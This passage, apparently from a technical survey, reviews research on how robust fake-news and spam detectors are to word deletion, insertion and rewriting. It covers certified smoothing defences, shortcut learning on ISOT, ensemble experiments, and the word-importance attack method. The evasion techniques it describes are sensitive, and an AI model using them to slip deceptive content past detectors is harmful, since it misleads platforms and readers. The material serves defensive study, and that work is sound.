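A platform can gain some extra protection by requiring fewer "fake" votes to flag an article. If a quarter of the copies is enough, an article that 95% of copies label fake stays flagged after up to 11 edits of any kind instead of five, or up to 25 deletions instead of 21. The lower threshold may also flag more real articles. On one malware collection, Huang and colleagues used this approach to raise the median guarantee for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 without losing accuracy.

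These guarantees apply to the original article, which the platform never sees if the writer edits it before posting. Suppose a submitted article gets the label "real" from 95% of its copies. The original may have been longer, so the insertion formula applies, and any original with up to six more words would also have been labeled "real". If the writer deleted more than six words, the detector might have flagged the original. The designer can use the 21-word guarantee to judge how well detection of a known fake would withstand editing, but not to establish that a submitted text is unedited.

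### Certified budgets on malware, reviews and news

*RS-Del* tested the method on Windows programs, deleting single bytes instead of words. For the larger guarantees it used p = 0.995, which left the model one byte in 200 on average. The model still classified 96.5% of the unedited files correctly, compared with 98.9% for the same kind of model without smoothing. Its certified accuracy at a budget of 128 bytes, meaning the share of files that it both labels correctly and certifies to that budget, was 91%. But the median budget was only about 0.06% of the file, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on news articles of a few hundred words.

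*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) treats an attack as a change to the lists of numbers that represent the words, combined with a change in word order. For deletion, its smoothing randomly sets some of these lists to zero. The paper reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news topics, Amazon reviews and film reviews, none of which is a deception task.

It is doubtful whether that certificate covers ordinary word removal. Huang and colleagues pointed out that when a writer deletes the first word, every later word moves up one place. In a text of n words that fills the model's whole input, the movements add up to 2(n − 1) places, but the certificate covers at most n. For a text of 415 words, the movements total 828 places and the certificate covers at most 415. They concluded that the certificate guarantees nothing against deletion for texts of more than two words. Deleting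 the first word is the worst case, since a deletion near the end moves fewer words, but an attacker can choose which word to delete. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, though their arithmetic is easy to check.

*CERT-ED* does include unreliable news. It uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on five collections, two of which are relevant here. LUN is a collection for detecting unreliable news, with articles of about 270 words on average. SatNews contains satirical and genuine news, with an average of about 385 words. LUN is closer to the propagandist's case because satire isn't usually meant to deceive.

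| Collection | Deletion rate | Accuracy on unedited articles | Median budget, any edits | Implied budget, deletions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUN | none | 99.2% | – | – |
| LUN | 80% | 98.9% | 3 | 16 |
| LUN | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 26 |
| LUN | 95% | 96.1% | 10 | 31 |
| LUN | 99% | 86.9% | 19 | 42 |
| SatNews | none | 94.2% | – | – |
| SatNews | 80% | 95.6% | 2 | 5 |
| SatNews | 90% | 93.2% | 5 | 16 |
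| SatNews | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 21 |
| SatNews | 99% | 85.8% | 16 | 35 |

The last column is calculated from the medians and was not reported by Huang and colleagues. A certified budget for edits of any kind implies a minimum lead for the winning label, and the deletion formula converts this lead into a number of deletions. This number is a lower limit because the actual lead may be larger. In an average LUN article, 26 deletions would remove nearly 10% of the words.

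At a deletion rate of 90%, the LUN median already reaches the maximum of six. This requires about 97% of an article's copies to get the same label, although each copy contains only about 27 scattered words. A fact-checker could do very little with those words, so the model must be classifying by style or topic.

The weaker results on film reviews fit this explanation. On IMDB, the same deletion rate lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median budget was only two edits. A single adjective or a "not" can decide whether a review is positive, and deletion removes it from most copies.

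The medians combine reliable and unreliable articles, but a platform mainly cares how well the "fake" label holds. Promising a budget for propaganda in particular would require a separate median for each label.

### Longer articles, shorter fragments

A fixed deletion rate leaves a short article with too few words and a long one with more than the model needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate grow with length:

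deletion rate = the larger of a set minimum and 1 − k ÷ (number of words)

On LUN, with a minimum deletion rate of 90% and k = 27, each copy of a 540-word article loses 95% of its words and keeps about 27, as many as a copy of a 270-word article. The proof becomes harder because an attacker who deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The program has to check each possible combination of deletions, insertions and replacements until it finds one that could change the label.

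This raised the mean certified budget on LUN from 4.9 edits to 5.7, and accuracy on unedited articles fell from 98.2% to 97.9%. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the fragment length separately for each range of article lengths. It reached a mean certified budget of 10.7 edits with 95.1% accuracy.

The main claim for these methods is that they certify up to 10^30 times as many altered versions of a typical text, but much of this gain comes from deleting more words. On LUN, AdaptDel+ covers about 10^67 versions of the median article, compared with 10^38 for *CERT-ED* at a 90% deletion rate. At a fixed 95% rate, *CERT-ED* covers about 10^61, with slightly better accuracy than AdaptDel+. Adapting to length therefore seems to help, but by much less than the main claim suggests.

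### Under actual attack

Huang and colleagues also ran five ready-made attacks on 1,000 articles from each collection. The attacks mostly replaced, inserted or misspelled words. On LUN, the unprotected RoBERTa kept 57% to 92% of its labels correct, depending on the attack, while the smoothed version at a 90% deletion rate kept 92% to 97%. On SatNews, the unprotected model kept 51% to 85% correct and the smoothed version 82% to 93%.

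These results somewhat overstate the strength of the defence. Each query to the smoothed detector takes 100 predictions, and the experimenters stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. The Clare attack ran out of time on every SatNews article it tried against the smoothed detector, so its 93% result doesn't show what an attacker with more time could do.

Transfer attacks avoid the time limit because the attacker alters the articles to fool the unprotected model. The smoothed version of RoBERTa correctly labelled 92% to 97% of the altered articles that had fooled the original on LUN, and 77% to 88% on SatNews. But those attacks weren't designed to defeat the vote.

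Larger certificates did not bring better results in such tests. With 200 articles per collection, Huang and colleagues found AdaptDel about as resistant as *CERT-ED*. On LUN, AdaptDel kept 92% to 96% correct and *CERT-ED* about 96%. A certificate describes the worst model consistent with the votes, and the real model is usually much better.

### Beyond the budget

A full rewrite changes far more words than the 19 edits in the best row of the table, so none of these guarantees cover it. The label may stay the same, but the certificate is not evidence that it will.

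Some edits that look small to a reader also count as many word edits. *CERT-ED* counts anything between two spaces as a word, so writing "s h o c k i n g" takes one replacement and seven insertions. Those eight edits are already more than the guarantee covers at p = 0.9. Moving a ten-word sentence to the end of the article takes ten deletions and ten insertions. Software could rejoin spaced-out letters before the vote, but only if its developers had anticipated the trick.

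If the detector calls a false story "real" with 95% of the votes, the certificate protects that wrong label too. Changing one word should also sometimes change the label. Deleting "not" from "the minister did not take the bribe" can turn a true report into a false one. *RS-Del* makes a similar point about two sentences that differ only in "likes" and "hates", where a guarantee against a single replacement forces an error on one of them.

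The other drawback is computing time. Certifying one LUN article with *CERT-ED* took 4.8 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, a platform with a million articles a day would need about 56 of these processors running continuously. AdaptDel+ cuts the time to 2.2 seconds, mainly because its fragments are shorter. The platform can also skip the certificate in daily use, since the vote resists deletions without it. Labelling with 1,000 copies takes roughly a fifth of the computation, which would reduce the 56 processors to about 11.

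## Measurements of how many words carry the signal

Voting over subsets of the words works only if the words left after a deletion still reveal the label. Verma measured how far this is true of ISOT while studying what the near-perfect scores on that collection mean.

### Deleting the strongest words from ISOT

Before the deletion tests, Verma removed the subject labels, the name "Reuters" and duplicate articles. Real and fake articles share no subject labels, so a detector given only those labels made no mistakes. A random split of the raw collection puts exact copies of 19% of the test articles in the training set.

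After cleaning, 38,826 articles remained, with 27,177 used for training and 7,766 for testing. The main probe was a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of the 50,000 most frequent words and word pairs, excluding very common words such as "the". Verma chose a linear detector because its weights make it easy to rank the words and remove the strongest.

The results are in F1. The two shares it combines are called precision (how many flagged articles are fake) and recall (how many fake articles the detector flags):

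F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the cleaned articles, the probe had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%, which gives an F1 of 0.981. With "Reuters" and the duplicates left in, F1 was 0.994, so they had added little. The baseline for comparison is 0.63, the F1 a detector would get by calling every test article fake.

Verma then ranked the single words by weight, ignoring sign, and removed the strongest from the vocabulary along with every pair that contained them.

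| Words removed | F1 | Errors in 7,766 test articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.981 | about 130 |
| 10 | 0.976 | about 170 |
| 50 | 0.966 | about 240 |
| 100 | 0.960 | about 280 |
| 500 | 0.938 | about 440 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 | about 520 |

The error counts are estimates based on F1 and the 3,580 fake articles in the test set. Removing the thousand strongest words quadruples the errors, which is worse than it looks from the change in F1. The probe still labels about 93% of the articles correctly without those words.

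Other results in the audit also suggest high redundancy. A detector that uses only the headlines gets an F1 of 0.927, and one that uses only the body gets 0.977, so either part can predict the label without the other. Cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 terms to 5,000 made almost no difference, but this is weaker evidence because the 5,000 were the most frequent terms and would have included strong cues like "said" and "video". Training on only 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933, which shows that the signal is easy to learn but not how many words carry it.

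### Why a retrained detector is not a detector under attack

The table does not show what happens when a writer deletes 100 words from an article. Verma does not say explicitly whether the probe was retrained after each deletion, but the description suggests it was, because the words are removed from the vocabulary entirely and the neighbouring tests of vocabulary size and training data each needed a newly trained detector.

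If the designer of the detector in the running example removes "shocking" and "exposed" from the vocabulary and retrains it, the detector can make up for much of the loss by giving more weight to "video" and to "featured", which it had not used before. If a writer instead deletes the same two words from one article, the weights stay the same and the detector still gives no weight to "featured", so the score falls to −0.7 and the article gets through.

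The deletions also differ from the ones an attacker would choose. Verma's twenty strongest words include "said" and four weekday names, which a propagandist has no reason to delete because they all count towards "real".

A direct measurement would keep the trained weights fixed and find, for each fake article, the smallest number of deletions that changes the label. Verma did not report this. The average training article contains 190 of the 50,000 words and pairs, so the number could be small even though the whole collection has thousands of usable words.

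Like the retrained probe, each member of an ensemble of overlapping detectors trains without some of the words. Judging by the probe, a member trained without the thousand strongest words can still be accurate on ISOT. But the probe kept about 29,000 other single words, whereas a member of a large ensemble might get only a tenth of the vocabulary. The accuracy of such a member has not been measured.

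### What the remaining words have in common

Most of the words that Verma's probe relies on come from the two house styles, either Reuters phrasing or web-publishing terms like "watch" and "Getty Images". A few of the strongest, such as "Obama", "Hillary" and "GOP", relate more to topic. Verma concluded that filtering out individual words could not rid ISOT of such cues, because the whole manner of writing differs between the two classes.

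Researchers call a detector's reliance on such cues shortcut learning. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) gives tone and topic as examples of these cues. A detector might learn that cheerful or political items are more likely to be real.

Because of shortcuts, the case for voting on ISOT is much weaker than the deletion results suggest. Of nine detectors with different vocabularies, one could identify Reuters by "said", another by the weekdays, and a third by the absence of picture credits. Deleting a few words would leave most of their votes unchanged, as the voting bounds require. But all nine would be classifying articles by publisher, so they would all be wrong whenever the publisher is a poor guide to the truth.

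A writer can exploit this by adopting newswire style throughout, and an editor could make that style a house rule. The switch may change dozens of words, far more than any certificate covers, but it takes the writer only one decision. The attack budget is measured in words because words are easy to count, but this overstates the effort of changing many words that all come from the same habit.

Conversely, an honest local newspaper that embeds videos and credits Getty Images could get nine votes for "fake", and the wide margin would make the wrong label look certain.

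### Changing the topic

Verma tested how far the learned style carries over to other subjects. The training set contained Reuters stories on US politics and fake articles labelled "News", "politics" or "left-news". The test set contained Reuters world news and fake articles labelled "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". In the test set, 12% of articles were fake, compared with 46% in the random split. Because a lower share of fakes reduces precision even if the detector is just as good, Verma also calculated F1 with the share brought back to 46%.

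| Detector | F1, random split | F1, new topics | F1, new topics, 46% fake | Real articles flagged, new topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.700 | 0.910 | 10% |
| Passive–aggressive | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.943 | 5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.999 | 0.259 | 0.689 | 77% |

(Passive–aggressive is a linear method that adjusts its weights one article at a time. The last column follows from the reported precision and recall.)

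The smaller share of fakes explains most of the linear detectors' drop, but not most of DistilBERT's. The best detector on the random split classified 77% of genuine Reuters world news as fake. It still ranked fake articles above real ones fairly well, and the best possible cutoff would have raised its F1 from 0.259 to 0.80. But a platform would need labelled articles on the new topics to find that cutoff. The platform could not have spotted the problem from the training data either, since DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the articles set aside for choosing the model. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and DistilBERT ranked the new articles less well than the passive–aggressive detector every time.

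The extra capacity of a neural network seems to have gone into fitting the shortcut more closely, which is a reason not to expect much from replacing an ensemble's linear members with neural ones. The older methods in Iceland's comparison also generalized better to fake news written by a language model, although no method was best throughout.

Performance dropped very little for any of the detectors when the data was split by date. ISOT mostly covers 2016 and 2017, and the publishers' habits hardly changed in that time, so testing on later articles does not expose the shortcut.

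An earlier test with a neural detector found a smaller effect. In *The Language of Fake News*, O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues (2018) kept every article mentioning "Trump" out of training, then tested on articles that mentioned him. MIT News reported an accuracy of 87%, compared with 93% under the usual split. Holding out one name is a less demanding test than Verma's, because Verma's subject labels also partly separate one kind of publication from another.

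### Changing the publisher

The ranking performance (ROC-AUC) of Verma's ISOT detectors fell to near chance on LIAR, at 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for passive–aggressive and 0.57 for DistilBERT. Every LIAR statement contained at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, so the linear detectors' low scores were not due to empty inputs.

LIAR is hard even for detectors trained on it. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, tried nine methods on the text of the statements alone. The most accurate, a linear SVM, classified 62% of statements correctly as real or fake. Always answering "real" gets 56% on Verma's version of the test. The failure of the ISOT detectors on LIAR is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because the text gave them little signal to use.

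Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, ran a fairer test because they used whole articles. They trained BERT on each of several collections and tested it on the others. Their F1 is the average of the F1 for "fake" and the F1 for "real", so it is not directly comparable with Verma's.

| Trained on | Tested on ISOT | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet |
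| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.354 | 0.224 |
| Kaggle | 0.816 | 0.631 | 0.437 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.482 | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.961 | 0.671 | 0.600 |

("Kaggle" here is a separate collection, not the copy of ISOT on the website of that name.)

The ISOT-trained detector was 55% accurate on Kaggle, and its F1 of 0.354 is exactly what a detector with that accuracy gets by giving every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake, it was 28.5% accurate, so it must have called most of the real articles fake. Together with DistilBERT's result on world news, this suggests that these detectors learned to recognise a narrow kind of Reuters story and treat nearly everything else as fake. Deleting words from a fake article would not do much to get it past such a detector, but adding Reuters phrasing might.

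Kishi and colleagues also found that training on a wider range of publishers helps. NELA-GT-2019 covers 261 news sources and labels each publisher rather than each article, so many of its labels are probably wrong for individual articles. Adding it to the ISOT training data raised F1 from 0.354 to 0.704 on Kaggle and from 0.224 to 0.589 on FakeNewsNet, while F1 on ISOT fell only from 0.999 to 0.993. In *Towards Trustworthy Deception Detection*, Glenski, Ayton and colleagues found that social media detectors did significantly worse on platforms they had not trained on, and that more diverse training data could reduce the loss.

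This is a reason to vary the publishers in an ensemble's training data before varying the words, because splitting the vocabulary cannot remove a cue that appears throughout it. A broad collection makes any one publisher's habits less useful, but it does not solve the problem. The detector trained on NELA-GT-2019 scored 0.787 on articles from the same collection and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, even though both editions follow the same labelling rules.

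### When true and false articles share a style

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well a detector works when the texts it must separate no longer differ in style. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. They took New York Times articles, deleted some occurrences of "not" or "no", and inserted the same number elsewhere, using a language model to choose plausible places. They then trained Grover, a neural detector of machine-written news, to separate the altered articles from the originals.

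Grover was 53% accurate with two changes per article and 65% accurate with ten, where guessing gives 50%. A person who did the same task with the negations highlighted got an F1 of 0.74 at two changes, compared with Grover's 0.53.

In a second test, a language model extended CNN articles with one-sentence answers to questions about them, and the researchers checked which answers were true. Grover separated true from false answers with 71% accuracy. Part of that accuracy came from answer length, since false answers tended to be longer and a detector that used only length got 56%. Grover was more accurate at separating machine-written answers from human ones, at 83%. On the true-or-false task, one volunteer without outside sources got an F1 of 0.68, and another who could look things up got 0.84.

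These articles have almost none of the redundancy that voting requires. The true and false versions of an article may differ only by a single "not" among hundreds of words. A detector cannot distinguish them if that word is missing from its input, and even with the word, it needs factual information to identify the false version.

### Collections with less redundancy

FEVER, a large set of true and false statements matched with evidence from Wikipedia, has a shortcut that depends on far fewer words than the one in ISOT. MIT News' *Better fact-checking for fake news* reports that the people who wrote the false statements tended to use phrases like "did not" and "yet to". When researchers built a test set in which such phrases no longer predicted the label, detectors' scores fell from 86% to 58%.

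An ensemble would have little else to rely on if a writer removed those phrases, but deleting "not" would reverse the writer's claim. Word removal is easiest when the telltale words are few and irrelevant to the message. ISOT has many telltale words, most of them irrelevant to the message, while the few in FEVER are often essential. When a word is essential, the writer can reword the claim instead, since "has yet to win" and "has never won" mean nearly the same.

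LIAR is the closest thing to a political news collection with low redundancy, but Hasan and colleagues measured accuracy on it, not how many words carry the signal. Two of their methods, random forest and Extra Trees, already vote over trees built from random selections of features. Both got 61% right, no better than the single linear SVM at 62%. On LIAR's original six-way scale, from "pants on fire" to "true", Extra Trees labelled 99.8% of its training statements correctly but only 26% of the test statements, so it had mostly memorised the training statements.

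Detectors that read only some of the words in such short statements would probably do even worse. If ten detectors with separate vocabularies split 6 to 4 in favour of the correct label, deleting a single word could tie the vote.

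## Experiments on word-count filters and their ensembles

The closest controlled tests of the proposed defence come from spam filtering. Most of the filters tested are linear detectors that record which words an email contains, much like the probe Verma trained on ISOT. The attacker changes a limited number of words to get spam delivered.

### Hiding bad words and adding good ones

Spammers edit their messages in two standard ways. *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) calls them bad word obfuscation and good word insertion. Obfuscation hides words typical of spam, usually by misspelling them. Insertion adds words that seldom appear in spam and therefore have negative weights.

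An article has a limited number of telltale words to delete, but a writer can keep adding words with negative weights as long as the text still reads acceptably. In the running example, "said" has a weight of −0.6, so adding three words of the same weight would lower the score from 1.6 to −0.2 without removing anything.

Inserting words seems to be the stronger attack on simple filters. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, cite a test by Lowd and Meek in which fairly few easily identified good words got about half of the blocked spam through. They also cite experiments on naive Bayes and SVM filters in which misspelling had little effect, but adding or substituting words lowered accuracy a lot. One countermeasure splits each email into segments and learns from those instead of the whole message. Its developers reported that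 it resisted good words better.

Most of the tests below let the attacker both add and remove words. An attacker who can only remove words has fewer options and needs at least as many changes, so the budgets in these tests are lower bounds for removal alone.

### Averaging filters to even out the weights

Several researchers had argued that ensembles are harder to evade because the attacker must defeat more than one member. Biggio and colleagues found no clear evidence for this, and they found one result against it, in which an impostor could fake just one trait and get past a biometric system that checks several. They examined a different reason ensembles might help, drawn from work on the weights of a single filter.

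Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, assumed an attacker who can guess which words are most informative, which isn't hard for spam. They proposed weighting words more evenly. One of their methods, averaging, trains several linear detectors on random subsets of the words and then averages each word's weight across the detectors. A strong word is missing from some of the subsets, so the detectors trained on those subsets have to rely more on weaker words. Kolcz and Teo supported the idea with intuition and some experiments.

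Averaging several linear detectors, unlike having them vote, produces another linear detector. It takes no more computation to run than one member, and an attacker who knows its weights can sort them as before to choose which words to remove.

Suppose a platform averages the original detector from the running example with one trained without "shocking" and "exposed". The second detector gives "video" and "featured" weights of 1.5 each, and "said" and the constant are the same in both. The article scores 1.6 on each detector and on their average, which weights "shocking" at 0.7, "exposed" at 0.45, "video" at 1.1 and "featured" at 0.75. Averaging spreads the evidence only to the extent that the detectors rely on different words. Both use "video", which is now the heaviest word, so two deletions are still enough. An attacker who deletes "video" and "featured" lowers the average score to −0.25.

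Biggio and colleagues tested this kind of averaging with random subspaces and with bagging, in which every detector reads all the words but trains on its own random sample of the emails. The experiments used TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 emails, about two-thirds of them spam. The detectors trained on the first 20,000 emails by date and were tested on the next 20,000, using the 20,000 words most informative about the label. Each ensemble had 5, 10 or 20 detectors.

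The performance measure was the share of spam caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. A single logistic regression caught 99.4% by this measure and a single SVM 99.3%. The ensembles caught between 99.2% and 99.7%, so averaging classifiers reduced detection little, if at all, on unedited mail.

The experimenters then simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The best-informed attacker knew every weight and used the attack described earlier, changing the heaviest words first. A partly informed attacker used the same ranking, but with 10,000 random pairs of words swapped. If the experimenters drew the pairs independently, about 37% of the words kept their correct places. An uninformed attacker picked words from a completely shuffled list.

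Against logistic regression, alone or in an ensemble, the best-informed attacker needed fewer than 20 changes to cut the share of spam caught to 80%. The partly informed attacker needed more than 60, and the uninformed one more than 400. The attacker's knowledge therefore affected the number of changes needed far more than the use of an ensemble did.

The ensembles helped somewhat against the best-informed attacker. Bagging made both logistic regression and the SVM more robust. Random subspaces made logistic regression slightly more robust with 10 or 20 members but not with five, and never helped the SVM.

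These results mostly followed the evenness of the weights. Biggio and colleagues measured evenness on a scale from 0 (one word has all the weight) to 1 (all words have equal weight). Five logistic regressions that each read 30% of the words had an average evenness of 0.258, lower than the 0.309 of a single regression. This is probably because about 17% of the words appear in no member's subset and get no weight. With 20 members, fewer than 0.1% of the words are left out.

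They repeated the experiment on SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter that adds up the weighted results of several hundred yes-or-no tests. Some tests look for spam words and others for faults such as malformed headers. Nine of the tests give the result of a built-in text classifier, and these are far more informative than the rest. The table compares how even the weights were in the two experiments, for ensembles of 20 members that each used half of the features or half of the training emails.

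| Filter | Evenness, words | Evenness, SpamAssassin tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, single | 0.309 | 0.200 |
| Logistic regression, random subspaces | 0.341 | 0.271 |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 0.346 | 0.196 |
| SVM, single | 0.233 | 0.147 |
| SVM, random subspaces | 0.248 | 0.365 |
| SVM, bagging | 0.265 | 0.154 |
| SpamAssassin's default weights | – | 0.601 |

On SpamAssassin, random subspaces almost always made the filter more robust to the best-informed attacker, while bagging made little difference. Bagged members all include the nine strong tests and rely on them, whereas members trained on random subsets often lack some of the nine and have to use other tests. With random subspaces, the SVM caught less spam, 97.3% instead of 98.3%. Random subspaces therefore look like the better choice when a few features dominate, as "Reuters" does in raw ISOT.

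SpamAssassin's developers tune its default weights by hand, partly because they don't trust learned weights to withstand attacks. The hand-tuned weights were much more robust than a single trained detector when the attacker knew everything. Single detectors did about as well when the attacker was only partly informed, and better when the changes were random. Evenly spread weights therefore mainly protect against an attacker who knows which words to change.

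### Switching between filters at random

A platform can also keep its detectors separate and pick one at random for each message. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli considered hiding information from the attacker by randomising an ensemble's decisions. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), they asked why and how ensembles might be harder to evade. They later wrote that both studies used a model with unrealistic assumptions and gave no clear-cut answer.

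*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* reports a small test with filters trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails. Each email's word counts were compressed into 20 numbers. The baseline filter used all 20. The alternative used two filters, each with ten of the 20 numbers chosen at random, and picked one of the two filters at random for each decision. The two sets of ten share five numbers on average.

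| | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One filter with all 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two filters with ten features each, used at random | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The experimenters calculated a separate attack for each defence. For the pair of filters, they assumed the attacker knew both filters but not which one would judge a given message. This is a stricter test than reusing the attack designed for the single filter, but switching randomly between the two filters still lost only 9 points, compared with 32 for the single filter.

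However, the attack applied the same shift to the 20 numbers for every message instead of deleting words. Each number combines many words, so deleting one word from an email could change all 20 and affect both filters at once. The test also left out averaging the two filters and taking a vote between them, so it cannot show whether the gain came from the random choice or from spreading the evidence.

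In the running example, getting past both detectors takes three deletions ("shocking", "video" and "featured"), one more than getting past their average. Two deletions get the article past only one detector, so it gets through half the time. But a writer who can keep posting the same article would succeed within three attempts about 88% of the time, unless the platform always gives the same text to the same detector.

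The same paper also has some evidence on how real spammers adapt. It follows the 20 numbers through ten quarters of email from 2001 to 2003. Spam moved steadily closer to legitimate mail, which barely changed. The paper then tests a single filter trained to withstand the expected shift and left unchanged for four years. Its accuracy hardly fell, whereas a naive Bayes filter trained on the same 2,000 emails got much worse. A defender who predicts the direction of the edits may therefore get a good deal of protection without an ensemble.

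### Training against the attack and choosing the words

FDROP trains a detector against the worst deletions, but its original tests deleted features at random. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) tested InvarSVM, which extends FDROP to account for added and rescaled features as well, against an attacker who chose the changes with perfect knowledge of the filter.

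They compared it with an ordinary SVM and two methods based on game theory. NashSVM treats the filter and the spammer as players who move at the same time, each with its own costs, and searches for a pair of strategies where neither can lower its cost by changing its own strategy alone. The new method, RNashSVM, lets both players choose at random, so training produces a range of possible weights for each word.

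The test used 1,000 words from TREC 2007, with 1,000 training emails and about 2,000 test emails in each of five repetitions. It measured how much spam each filter caught while flagging at most 1% of legitimate mail. All four filters did very well on unedited mail. As the attacker changed more words, only InvarSVM and RNashSVM held up better than the ordinary SVM.

Rota Bulò and colleagues attributed the improvement to more uniform weights, as in the experiments on averaging. InvarSVM uses no randomness, so randomness doesn't seem to be necessary for the gain. They left the exact role of randomness open. They chose the settings of every method, including the ordinary SVM, by how well it resisted the same kind of attack on separate emails. A platform that guessed the attack wrongly might see a smaller difference.

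Designers can also choose the vocabulary with evasion in mind. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, the source of the "che4p" example, builds on the finding that using fewer features can make a detector easier to evade. Its method evaluates a set of features by both its accuracy and how much an attacker would have to change. That finding matters for ensembles of overlapping detectors because each member has a reduced vocabulary by design.

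### Neural spam filters in 2025

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural filters, which were closer to current practice than the filters in earlier experiments. Five were trained from scratch: an LSTM, which processes words in order; an LSTM with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each word; a CNN, which processes short runs of words; a plain dense network; and a small transformer. The sixth was the pre-trained DistilBERT.

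The attacker could see the spam score of any text but not the filter's weights. To find the words that signal spam, the experimenters gave the LSTM filter one word at a time and recorded each word's score. They then attacked 3% of the words in the Enron collection, which contains about 34,000 emails. The table shows each filter's accuracy after they deleted the chosen words, replaced them with a marker for an unknown word, or inserted random letters into them.

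| Filter | No attack | Deleted | Unknown-word marker | Letters inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 98.6% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 79.9% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 77.6% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 81.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% |

The LSTM lost the most accuracy when words were deleted, and the LSTM and DistilBERT lost the most when words were replaced with the unknown-word marker. About half of the test emails were spam, so an accuracy of 55% is not much better than delivering everything. The word scores came from the LSTM, so the attack was transferred to the other five filters, which might have done worse against an attack designed for them.

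Hotoğlu and colleagues concluded that replacing words with the unknown-word marker reduces accuracy more than deleting them, but this holds only for the LSTM, the LSTM with attention and DistilBERT. The CNN and the dense network lost more accuracy from deletion, and the transformer did about equally badly on both.

For the five filters trained from scratch, inserting letters into a word had almost exactly the same effect as deleting it, probably because their software drops any string it doesn't recognise. DistilBERT breaks unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces and processes those, so a misspelled word leaves some misleading input behind. Misspelling is therefore a good substitute for deletion in tests of word-based filters, but not in tests of models like BERT.

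How the attacker chose the words mattered a great deal. In another test, the experimenters replaced each word in an email in turn and recorded how much the LSTM's result changed. Deleting the words chosen this way left the six filters 88% to 97% accurate, even though the search took hours instead of less than a minute. This could be because some emails contain several words that are each enough for the label. Replacing any one of them then changes the result little, so the search misses them all. Scoring each word by itself avoids this problem.

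Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 94% and 97%, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam was also fairly harmless for five of the filters, lowering their accuracy by between 0.1 and 7 points. The table shows the CNN's accuracy falling to 59%, which contradicts the paper's summary, and two of the table's entries seem to be swapped.

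The experimenters removed punctuation and common words and reduced the rest to stems before training. They attacked legitimate emails as well as spam and set no limit on how many words an email could lose. The accuracies show which filters are fragile, but not how many words an attacker would have to delete from a readable message to get it misclassified.

### From spam to fake news

Even weights should also help with news, because a linear news detector adds up its words in the same way. Which ensemble would provide this benefit depends on the collection. Removing the ten strongest words from cleaned ISOT hardly changed Verma's results, so that collection probably resembles the TREC words more than the SpamAssassin tests. Bagging might then help as much as random subspaces, although every bagged detector uses the full vocabulary and the voting theorems would give the ensemble no guarantee.

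The numbers of changes carry over less well from spam to news. Twenty changes would be about 5% of an average ISOT article, but the changes in the TREC experiments included added words, and nobody checked whether the altered spam still made sense. The telltale words in spam also often name the product or the offer, so a spammer has to disguise them and keep them readable rather than delete them. Deletion should therefore be easier in news than in spam, at least where the telltale words are a matter of style.

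None of these experiments counted votes among detectors with overlapping vocabularies. Averaging produces a single set of weights, and random switching uses one detector at a time. The experiments support the idea that different vocabularies can spread the evidence, but they don't measure how many word deletions a majority vote can withstand, especially against an attacker who models the whole ensemble.

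Spam experiments suggest that full rewriting could also defeat text classifiers. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six spam filters on the Enron collection and tested them on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. DistilBERT was 71% accurate, while the other five scored between 32% and 46%, worse than random guessing. GPT-3.5 wrote these emails from scratch instead of rewording flagged ones, and the legitimate emails were unfamiliar too, so the result mostly shows how badly the filters handle new wording. A propagandist with a language model can produce new wording just as easily.

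## Experiments on neural fake-news detectors

Words have no fixed weights in a neural detector, so most attacks on these detectors first identify which words matter in a given article and then edit those words.

### Finding the words that matter

The usual method takes one word out of the text, notes how the detector's score changes, puts the word back and moves on to the next. In symbols:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score of the text without that word

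Here the score is the detector's output for the label it gives the full text. The attack then edits words one at a time, from most to least important, until the label changes.

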